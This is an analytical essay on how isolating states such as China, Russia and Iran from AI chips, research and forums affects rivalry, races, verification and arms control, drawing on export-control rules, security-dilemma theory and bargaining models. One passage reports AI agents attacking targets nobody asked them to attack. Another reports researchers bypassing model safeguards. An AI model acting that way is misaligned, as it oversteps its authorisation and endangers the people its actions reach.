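# Isolating states from AI cooperation: effects on rivalry, verification and arms control

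## What it means to cut a state off from AI cooperation

Isolation means cutting a state off, wholly or partly, from AI inputs, joint research or international bodies. In the week of 16 November 2026, the United States tightened China's isolation and talked to China about AI. On Monday, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. On Thursday, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting, summarised in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chips.

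A government that withholds chips from a rival may later want that rival to agree to a limit and to some way of checking that it complies. Whether withholding chips makes this harder is disputed, and part of the confusion is that "isolation" can mean several quite different things.

### Four forms of isolation

Most of the public argument is about denial of inputs: chips, the machines that make chips, and rented computing. The usual instrument is the export control, a rule that forbids or licenses the sale of goods, technology or services to given countries or buyers. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In December 2024 it went further upstream, with a package meant to impair China's ability to make such chips itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to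 Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). (The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department's export-control office.)

US export rules left a gap for remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because nothing ships to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule addresses that gap for companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes, by the count in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

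All three states are denied inputs, but to different degrees. Russia has faced sweeping Western export bans since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Iran has been under a near-total American trade embargo for much longer. The restrictions on China are milder and less steady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, ten months before the same bureau tightened the rules on data centres.

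Controls on knowledge and people are patchier. In January 2025 the Biden administration put an export control on the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and let anyone who holds them run it. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew it. Controls on people have lasted longer. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the October 2023 rules limit what "U.S. persons" may do for chipmaking in countries of concern. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to their country's military-linked research programmes from entering the United States. Much knowledge remains available despite these controls, because researchers publish their papers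 and some companies release their models' weights for anyone to download.

A state may also be excluded from the official forums where governments discuss AI risk, though a state excluded from one may take part in another. In November 2024, ten founding members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to link the government offices that test advanced models. China, Russia and Iran were not among them. But China had attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and signed its declaration, which Russia and Iran did not sign.

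A state may also choose to join a rival bloc. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which no Western government would object to. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan and South Korea among its first members.

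Iran is the clearest example of a state that cannot lawfully buy AI chips but still takes part in international talks on AI. Its ambassador signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that the ambassador used the occasion to say that Iran wants a part in writing international rules. Earlier that month, an Iranian official spoke at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* lists his proposals, which included legal rules against destructive military uses of AI on civilians and shared data centres for non-military work. One would expect the request for shared data centres from a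 country that takes part in the talks but cannot lawfully buy the chips.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for talks on nuclear risks, but The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* does not list AI among the results. The one official channel on AI incidents under discussion is between Washington and Beijing, without Russia.

One form of isolation may also lead to another. In December 2024 an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that Saudi Arabia was setting up more joint ventures with Chinese firms while facing limits on its purchases of American chips, and had put $400 million into the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. This is only suggestive, since a rich country with AI ambitions might have bought from both sides anyway. Brazil and Indonesia are a similar case. Both signed the WAICO agreement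 in July, and in November Washington included both on its list of five countries whose companies need a licence for advanced chips, because of the risk that the chips end up in China.

### Why chips are the usual target

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. It matters because of how developers train frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. The developer has it predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error, repeating this trillions of times. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the error falls smoothly as compute grows, by roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase. Better algorithms and data also help, so compute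 alone does not determine who leads, but a developer short of compute has to compensate in other ways.

The amounts are easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of text fragments it sees. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had 405 billion values and saw about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that year, does about 400 trillion useful operations a second in such work. Alone it would need some 3,000 years. Sixteen thousand of them need about ten weeks, and nobody assembles sixteen thousand such chips by accident or in a garage.

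Few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. A new factory of that class costs more than $20 billion, and the know-how took decades to build. The United States also claims legal authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim. Washington can therefore restrict much of the world's supply with the help of a few allies.

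Regulators can also count chips and measure their performance, but they have no comparable way to measure an engineer's knowledge of training methods. American regulators score each chip by its "total processing performance" and add up the scores across a data centre; an H100 scores 15,832 and Nvidia's newer B300 scores 54,000, according to National Law Review.

The chip chokepoint has limits. The Carnegie Endowment article described the American advantage in leading chips as stable "for now" and cautioned that forecasts of Chinese production are very uncertain. It also noted that running a finished model may require fewer top-end chips than training one. So a state without access to the best chips may fall behind at the frontier but still use AI widely, including in its armed forces.

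### The security dilemma

The worry about isolation draws on an older theory, the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued, roughly, that where no higher authority protects states from one another, each has to consider that another may attack it, so it builds up its strength to be safe. Even if no state wants war, its neighbours cannot be sure what that strength is for, so they build up their own, and the first state then has more reason for fear than when it started.

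In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that two variables determine whether the dilemma is severe or mild.

One factor is the offence-defence balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis tested this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend more, two states that both want safety can each get it only by outspending the other, which is impossible. The balance also includes how much a state gains by striking first. When that gain is large, a state in a crisis cannot safely wait to see what its rival does.

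The other variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell defensive or civilian uses of a technology from offensive or military ones. A fortress, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a state that wants only to be safe can buy defensive arms, and its rivals can infer its intentions from the purchase. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

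| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell the two apart** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety still arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but each state can be safe without outrunning the other |
| **Outsiders can tell the two apart** | Aggression may pay, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | Safest: little reason to arm against a peaceful neighbour |

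AI has low distinguishability, meaning that its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its controls on the grounds that the same class of advanced chip serves both weapon systems and AI. In a 2024 notice, it said that AI running on such chips can speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and improve radar, jamming and signals intelligence. The same hardware runs chatbots and drug research. A satellite can photograph a data centre, its cooling plant and its power lines, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. Inspecting the finished model doesn't help much either, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can be used to fix its owner's systems or to break into someone else's.

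Regulators also can't tell from a chip how it will be used, so the November 2026 rule in effect sorts chips by customer, exempting systems that online retailers and social media companies use. But a customer can change its business after delivery.

How AI affects the offence-defence balance is much less settled, and depends a good deal on how quickly AI's effects arrive. The Carnegie Endowment article describes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that breakthroughs within a few years could shift the balance of power between states. If the shift is abrupt, being second is dangerous, and states face incentives similar to those they would face if attack were easier than defence. Others in the same article expect AI to take decades to spread through economies. If they are right, a state can tolerate being second.

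An export control can itself contribute to a security dilemma. Washington describes its chip rules as protection against a stronger Chinese military, and Beijing responded to the November rule within a day by threatening countermeasures, The Straits Times reported. But a security dilemma exists only if both sides would settle for being safe, a condition that people who invoke the theory often skip. If one state wants domination, arming against it is a response to a real threat, and reassuring it would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement over isolating China is about which kind of state each side thinks it is facing.

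### Limits, checks and hotlines

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or military activity, mostly between states that are not friendly. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated it as a form of cooperation between potential enemies, who can dislike each other and still both prefer to avoid a war.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. States can do some of this without anyone's permission at the time, using their own satellites and other tools, which diplomats call national technical means. The rest needs consent, as when inspectors enter a base. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for both. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, until it expired in February 2026.

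A confidence-building measure reduces misreading without limiting capability. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, did not remove any missiles. Such measures are easier to agree on than weapons limits because they require less trust. A party that ignores the hotline gains little and the other side soon notices, whereas a party that secretly exceeds a cap on weapons may gain a great deal.

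The incident-notification mechanism that Washington and Beijing have agreed in principle to explore would be a confidence-building measure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said after Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions by "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his account beside Xinhua's, in which Xi says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even in Bessent's version, the agreement is a promise about conduct and would not limit how capable a system either country may build.

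Three positions on isolation compete. One is the case for denial: keep advanced AI from rivals, because a lead is worth having and dangerous capabilities are safer in fewer hands. Its critics hold that isolation makes rivals race and conceal, and so destroys the conditions for any later agreement. Advocates of limited cooperation would leave many controls in place and work with rivals anyway on a few shared dangers. The disagreement between them turns largely on five points:

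- whether export controls have held China back;
- whether exclusion drives states to race, for which there is a formal game as well as evidence;
- whether anyone can verify limits on AI once the rivals' supply chains have separated;
- what states did when others shut them out of earlier technologies;
- whether agreement is possible across rival AI blocs, where the record of arms control between enemies is the nearest precedent.

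## The case for denying rivals advanced AI

The case for denial starts with the claim that advanced AI adds to nearly every kind of national power. A government can't keep ideas from a rival for long, but it can withhold chips. Withholding them, the argument goes, gives the government time to make its own AI safe, and gives a rival that sees no way to catch up more reason to accept limits. Few advocates accept every part of this argument, and some who want the tightest controls think no agreement with Beijing is worth having.

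### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the policy in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he said the United States had used a "sliding scale" for certain key technologies, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022). This approach lets a rival keep buying better equipment, because the limit rises as the frontier moves. Sullivan thought this was no longer safe for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department issued its first broad chip controls on China three weeks later.

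Sullivan also said that the controls Western governments placed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than preventive, because they could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken their forces. He thus endorsed two different aims, staying ahead of a rival and weakening it, and he did not say how large a lead would be enough. A Chinese official reading the speech could reasonably conclude that the controls would tighten whatever China did.

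### Why AI, and why chips

Sullivan counted computing among three families of technology that he called "force multipliers". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. They argue that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI, both for its economy and for war. Because the same technology serves both purposes, they would deny it to China and its allies as broadly as possible. Sullivan supplied a premise for this in a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has no meaningful separation between military and civilian work, so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into its security effort. The November 2026 rule exempts some civilian customers, so it is narrower than what Dodge and Hochberg propose.

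In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) quoted in Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argued that Chinese projects that took the lead could dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones.

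Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks this skips several steps. Drones need factories, minerals, engineers and supply lines as well as a good model, and one country might have the best models while another has the best robots. This objection is fair for AI as it has mostly developed so far, where a few months' lead on a leaderboard does not decide a war. It is less convincing if AI systems start doing much of the research behind the next ones, because a small lead could then grow on its own. Amodei thinks this process has begun. He had already argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it might make a temporary lead durable. The urgent version of the case therefore rests on a process he also regards as one of the gravest dangers in AI.

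The argument focuses on chips because methods and engineers are harder to keep from a rival. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Because Chhabra specified "controllable", the claim can be true even if talent matters more, provided that nobody can do much about talent.

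In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry in the meantime. That May, while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a paper arguing that the American task was largely to avoid squandering an existing advantage.

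Chinese successes have not weakened Amodei's view. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong and cheap models in January 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. The argument behind this is sensible. If a Chinese company learns to get twice as much from each chip, it loses twice as much for each chip it fails to buy. His view would be weakened if a Chinese company matched the American frontier with far fewer chips and stayed level as both sides scaled up.

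Anthropic also has money at stake. It competes with Chinese developers whose models often cost less, and since September 2025 it has refused service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the AI industry benefits from the race story it tells. The story could still be true, but the industry's interest in it is a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell AI.

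### How much time a lead buys

Amodei's September essay connects the lead to safety. He wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time for testing and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. But in Bauschard's summary of the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

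If American companies slow down while Chinese companies keep their pace, the time they can gain before the Chinese catch up equals the American lead, however much they slow down. Suppose the lead is six months and American companies go at half speed. After a year they have made six months' progress, the Chinese have made twelve, and the lead is gone. The slowdown has gained six months. At quarter speed, the lead runs out after eight months, in which the Americans make two months' progress, so they again gain six months.

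ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the US, well short of the year or two that Amodei would like. To get that much time, he needs a longer US lead, China's agreement, or Chinese companies that slow down when American ones do.

Amodei's requests to Washington concern how long the US lead over China lasts. He asked it not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

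ChinaTalk's article argues that Chinese companies would slow down too. They save effort by learning from American models' outputs and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. Without this, the article estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. The article concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. Nobody can check the 13-to-14-month estimate directly, because Chinese companies do have American companies to follow. But the article gives good reason to doubt the assumption, in the simple sum above, that Chinese companies would keep their pace.

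A lead in AI gives a country time to be careful, but the country may not use it. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic has used a little of the time. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

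He also expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But his own essay casts doubt on how well American companies prevent them. In it, he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

### Does a larger lead make bargaining easier?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, block or delay its adversaries' access, and use the resulting AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

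Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there in autumn 2026 that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. This belief complicates any talks on AI cooperation, he said, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Advocates of denial can argue from this that talks would become easier if the United States widened the gap until China no longer believed it could catch up.

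*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, sets out a simple model of bargaining between rivals that adapts easily to a technology race. Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 1, China's chance of winning is p, and each side loses c by racing, where c includes the risk of an accident. China will accept any deal that gives it a share of at least p − c, because that is what it expects from racing. By the same reasoning, the United States will accept any deal that gives China at most p + c.

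Let c be 0.1. If both sides put China's chance of winning at 40%, both would accept any share for China between 30% and 50%. Now suppose chip controls cut that chance to 20%. The range becomes 10% to 30%, which is as wide as before. The controls get the United States better terms but don't make a deal more likely, because the Americans also have less reason to settle.

The two sides may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If China thinks it has a 40% chance of winning and the United States thinks China has a 10% chance, China will demand at least 30% and the United States will offer at most 20%, so no deal is possible. Controls that made the American lead obvious to both sides would remove the disagreement about the odds, and I think that is the best reading of the claim that a larger lead helps.

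 A near-tie that both sides recognised would fix it just as well.

So far the gap is unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but KPBS notes that by some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones. In the model, a higher c also widens the range, so greater fear of an AI accident in both governments could do more for an agreement than another year of American lead.

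### Denial without a deal

Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China advanced AI and make no bargain with it. They say Beijing favours arms control for AI because China is behind in models and hardware, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it, and because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear treaties. Their evidence about China itself concerns trade agreements, where they say it takes the benefits and avoids the duties. That is a reason for suspicion, but the stakes and the means of checking are quite different in arms control.

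Their other argument would hold even if Beijing were honest. Arms control, as they describe it, counts weapons and caps the number. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. The two countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings suit none of these. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. (A note at the end of the paper discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors.)

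This is in some tension with Dodge and Hochberg's own policy. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from rivals, two governments might also be able to track them well enough to enforce a cap. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that denial is easier, because a supplier has to watch a few factories and their shipments, whereas an inspector has to learn what is running in another country's data centres, perhaps on chips that country made itself. That seems right, but they also admit that denial is going badly. They cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

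The journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's paper adds a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled and the company withdrew them from public release. The department was reportedly responding to researchers who had bypassed the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg think no leading model could meet a standard that required its safeguards to be impossible to bypass, which leaves hardware controls as the more dependable option.

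Dodge and Hochberg directly oppose Amodei on pace, wanting the United States to go "as quickly as possible". They also disagree with him about Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Amodei likened his coalition's offer to Atoms for Peace, but Dodge and Hochberg regard it as a warning because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

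### The closing window

A large lead in AI may frighten a rival into acting rashly. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

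Dodge and Hochberg would reply that Beijing's aims do not depend on American chip policy. They say China is already planning an invasion of Taiwan, and that Washington can limit China's capabilities but cannot control its intentions. China's conduct since 2022 gives this reply some support, because it has responded to the controls without using force. According to Turkel, in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, it sped up its own chip production and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need.

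But China did so while it could still hope to catch up. A state has the most incentive to gamble when it can still contest a rival's advantage but expects to lose the chance soon. A narrow lead that suddenly widens is more likely to put a state in that position than a large, long-standing lead, and a lead of six or seven months could widen suddenly in a technology that is speeding up. Complete denial may also remove a restraint on China. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul argues that a China wholly independent of the American economy would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan, and favours selective controls partly for this reason.

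Sullivan's answer is to "compete like hell" while managing the competition through intensive diplomacy, which is how he described the later Biden years in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks this approach can survive even very powerful AI. It survived the first years of the controls, but neither side then had AI that could decide a war.

### Permanent, or for trade?

Advocates of "lead first, negotiate later" have to explain why the leader would still negotiate. In Fearon's terms, a United States that expects a 90% chance of winning will not want to honour terms it offered when it expected a 60% chance, and no president can bind the next. Chinese officials have seen Washington loosen chip rules in January 2026 and tighten them in November.

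Amodei's partial reply is that the leading country still wants something from its rival, because being ahead does not protect it from an AI accident in someone else's data centre. KPBS quotes him as accepting that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". This shared interest makes a promise to negotiate over accidents and loss of control fairly believable, but it does little for a promise to share power or lift controls. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) quoted by Common Dreams. Beijing's public reaction was hostile, and the state-run *Global Times* called his September essay a "Cold War playbook". Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China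 Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), treat denial as a bargaining tool. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. This partly avoids the problem of the distant promise, because China would get something as soon as it agreed. It also requires Washington to hold something back, because a government that has already cut off everything, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, has little left to threaten. If that government also never intends to restore supply, it has nothing to offer.

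Supporters of strict controls on China differ over how far to extend them. Nury Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute in early 2025, warned that limits on friendly countries would push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

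The Trump administration's policy fits none of these designs neatly. Bessent says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead, yet Washington still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. He also says the understanding on human control of military AI has "nothing to do with competition", which implies that some agreements don't have to wait until China stops trying to catch up. He reports that China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. If that continues, American chips will lose value as a bargaining tool whether or not Washington decides to trade them. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten years is achievable only with much better enforcement.

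## The case that isolation makes rivals race and conceal

If the American chokepoints in chipmaking last only another five or ten years, what China does in that time matters a lot. Critics of isolation expect China to build its own chip supply, speed up its AI programme and let foreigners see less of that programme. They say isolation will therefore make a limit on AI harder to agree on and verify when the two governments eventually want one.

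The argument has five steps, and any of them could be wrong:

1. The rival reads the controls as containment, meaning an attempt to hold it back generally rather than to deny it particular weapons.
2. Its government pays for substitutes, and hurries.
3. Trade and scientific contact with the rival shrink.
4. Outsiders know less about the rival's AI, partly because it hides more.
5. With less trade and access at stake, the rival loses less by refusing limits.

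*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay by Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, gives the fullest version of this argument. Triolo is a consultant on Chinese technology policy whose firm advises companies that do business in China, so he has an interest in the matter, as Anthropic does on the other side. Three academic papers supply parts of the argument.

### Does Beijing see containment?

On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington restricted Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). (Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual name for American rules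 that bind foreign companies abroad.) The commerce ministry said Washington had abused export controls and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, while Guo said only that it went against understandings between the two sides.

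Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, had objected a day earlier to "exclusive groupings" in AI. Global Times reported that she was answering a question about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains.

These are official positions and do not reveal motives. A government that had always planned to replace American chips would have complained in much the same words. The complaints also concern trade and sovereignty. In state media's reports of the statements, neither ministry connected chips to AI safety or said China would refuse limits on AI because of the controls.

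American officials have described their aims in two ways. Jake Sullivan called the policy a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies of military use and open trade in the rest (discussed in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). But in December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Allen (2025) treats her remark as a clear outline of American strategy. Someone in Beijing who read only Raimondo's statement would have good reason to call the policy containment.

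Triolo writes that the researchers who first proposed restricting computing power wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but that in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. He adds that the policy's designers almost never consider the medical and climate research that AI could also bring China. In another essay, *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, he argues that the controls have spread from a narrow set of technologies to large parts of the chip industry.

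Some Chinese commentators see less planning behind US policy. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the November rule was hasty and reflected "departmental power struggles" in Washington, although he still called the wider policy containment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Officials who think like Zhou could attribute a new chip rule to a single agency and wait to see whether the president supports it.

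### From substitutes to a race

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that export controls "often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and R&D". ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) explains how this can happen without any order from Beijing. Chinese companies that can no longer count on American chips have a reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers that Nvidia would otherwise have kept. States have paid for substitutes before. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes.

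A formal model by Yoon and colleagues partly supports this claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes the model as showing that very strict controls backfire because the rival innovates faster, very loose ones fail because the rival keeps getting around them, and controls somewhere in between work best. This result counts against cutting China off completely, but it doesn't support lifting the controls.

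Liu and Lee also make a legal case against the controls, which China has complained about to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI of the main treaty on trade in goods lets a member break the rules to protect its "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military and emergencies in international relations. Liu and Lee argue that commercial chips and AI models don't qualify, even when they also have military uses. Other legal scholars disagree. A win for China would strengthen its grievance but provide little evidence about whether exclusion leads to secrecy, a harm that Liu and Lee don't list in their abstract.

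A country can also replace foreign chips without racing anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a state races if it acts mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do. AGI means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A state that wants to win such a race should avoid anything that slows its own AI and try to slow its competitors, so chip controls can themselves be part of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to AGI has begun.

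Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The table shows one state's payoffs. The figures outside the brackets are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, and only the order of those figures matters.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 3 (3) | 0 (−1.5) |
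| **It races** | 4 (2.5) | 2 (0.5) |

Racing gets a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a race is also dangerous for the winner, which might lose control of its own AI, or whose rival might start a war to stop it from finishing first.

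The figures in brackets illustrate this objection by subtracting 1.5, for the shared danger, from every outcome in which either state races. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now does best to hold back too, because holding back gives it 3 and racing gives it 2.5. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing gives it 0.5 and holding back gives it −1.5. With these figures, a state holds back only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that its rival is racing. Subtracting 3 instead of 1.5 raises the threshold to 50%.

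This seems the most convincing form of the claim that isolation causes racing. The controls only have to persuade Beijing that Washington is probably racing, even if they do not make China angry or poor. The less Beijing fears an AI disaster, the less persuasion it needs. *Against racing to AGI* helps to explain why a rival's interpretation of the controls could matter so much, but it assumes rather than shows that exclusion changes what the rival believes.

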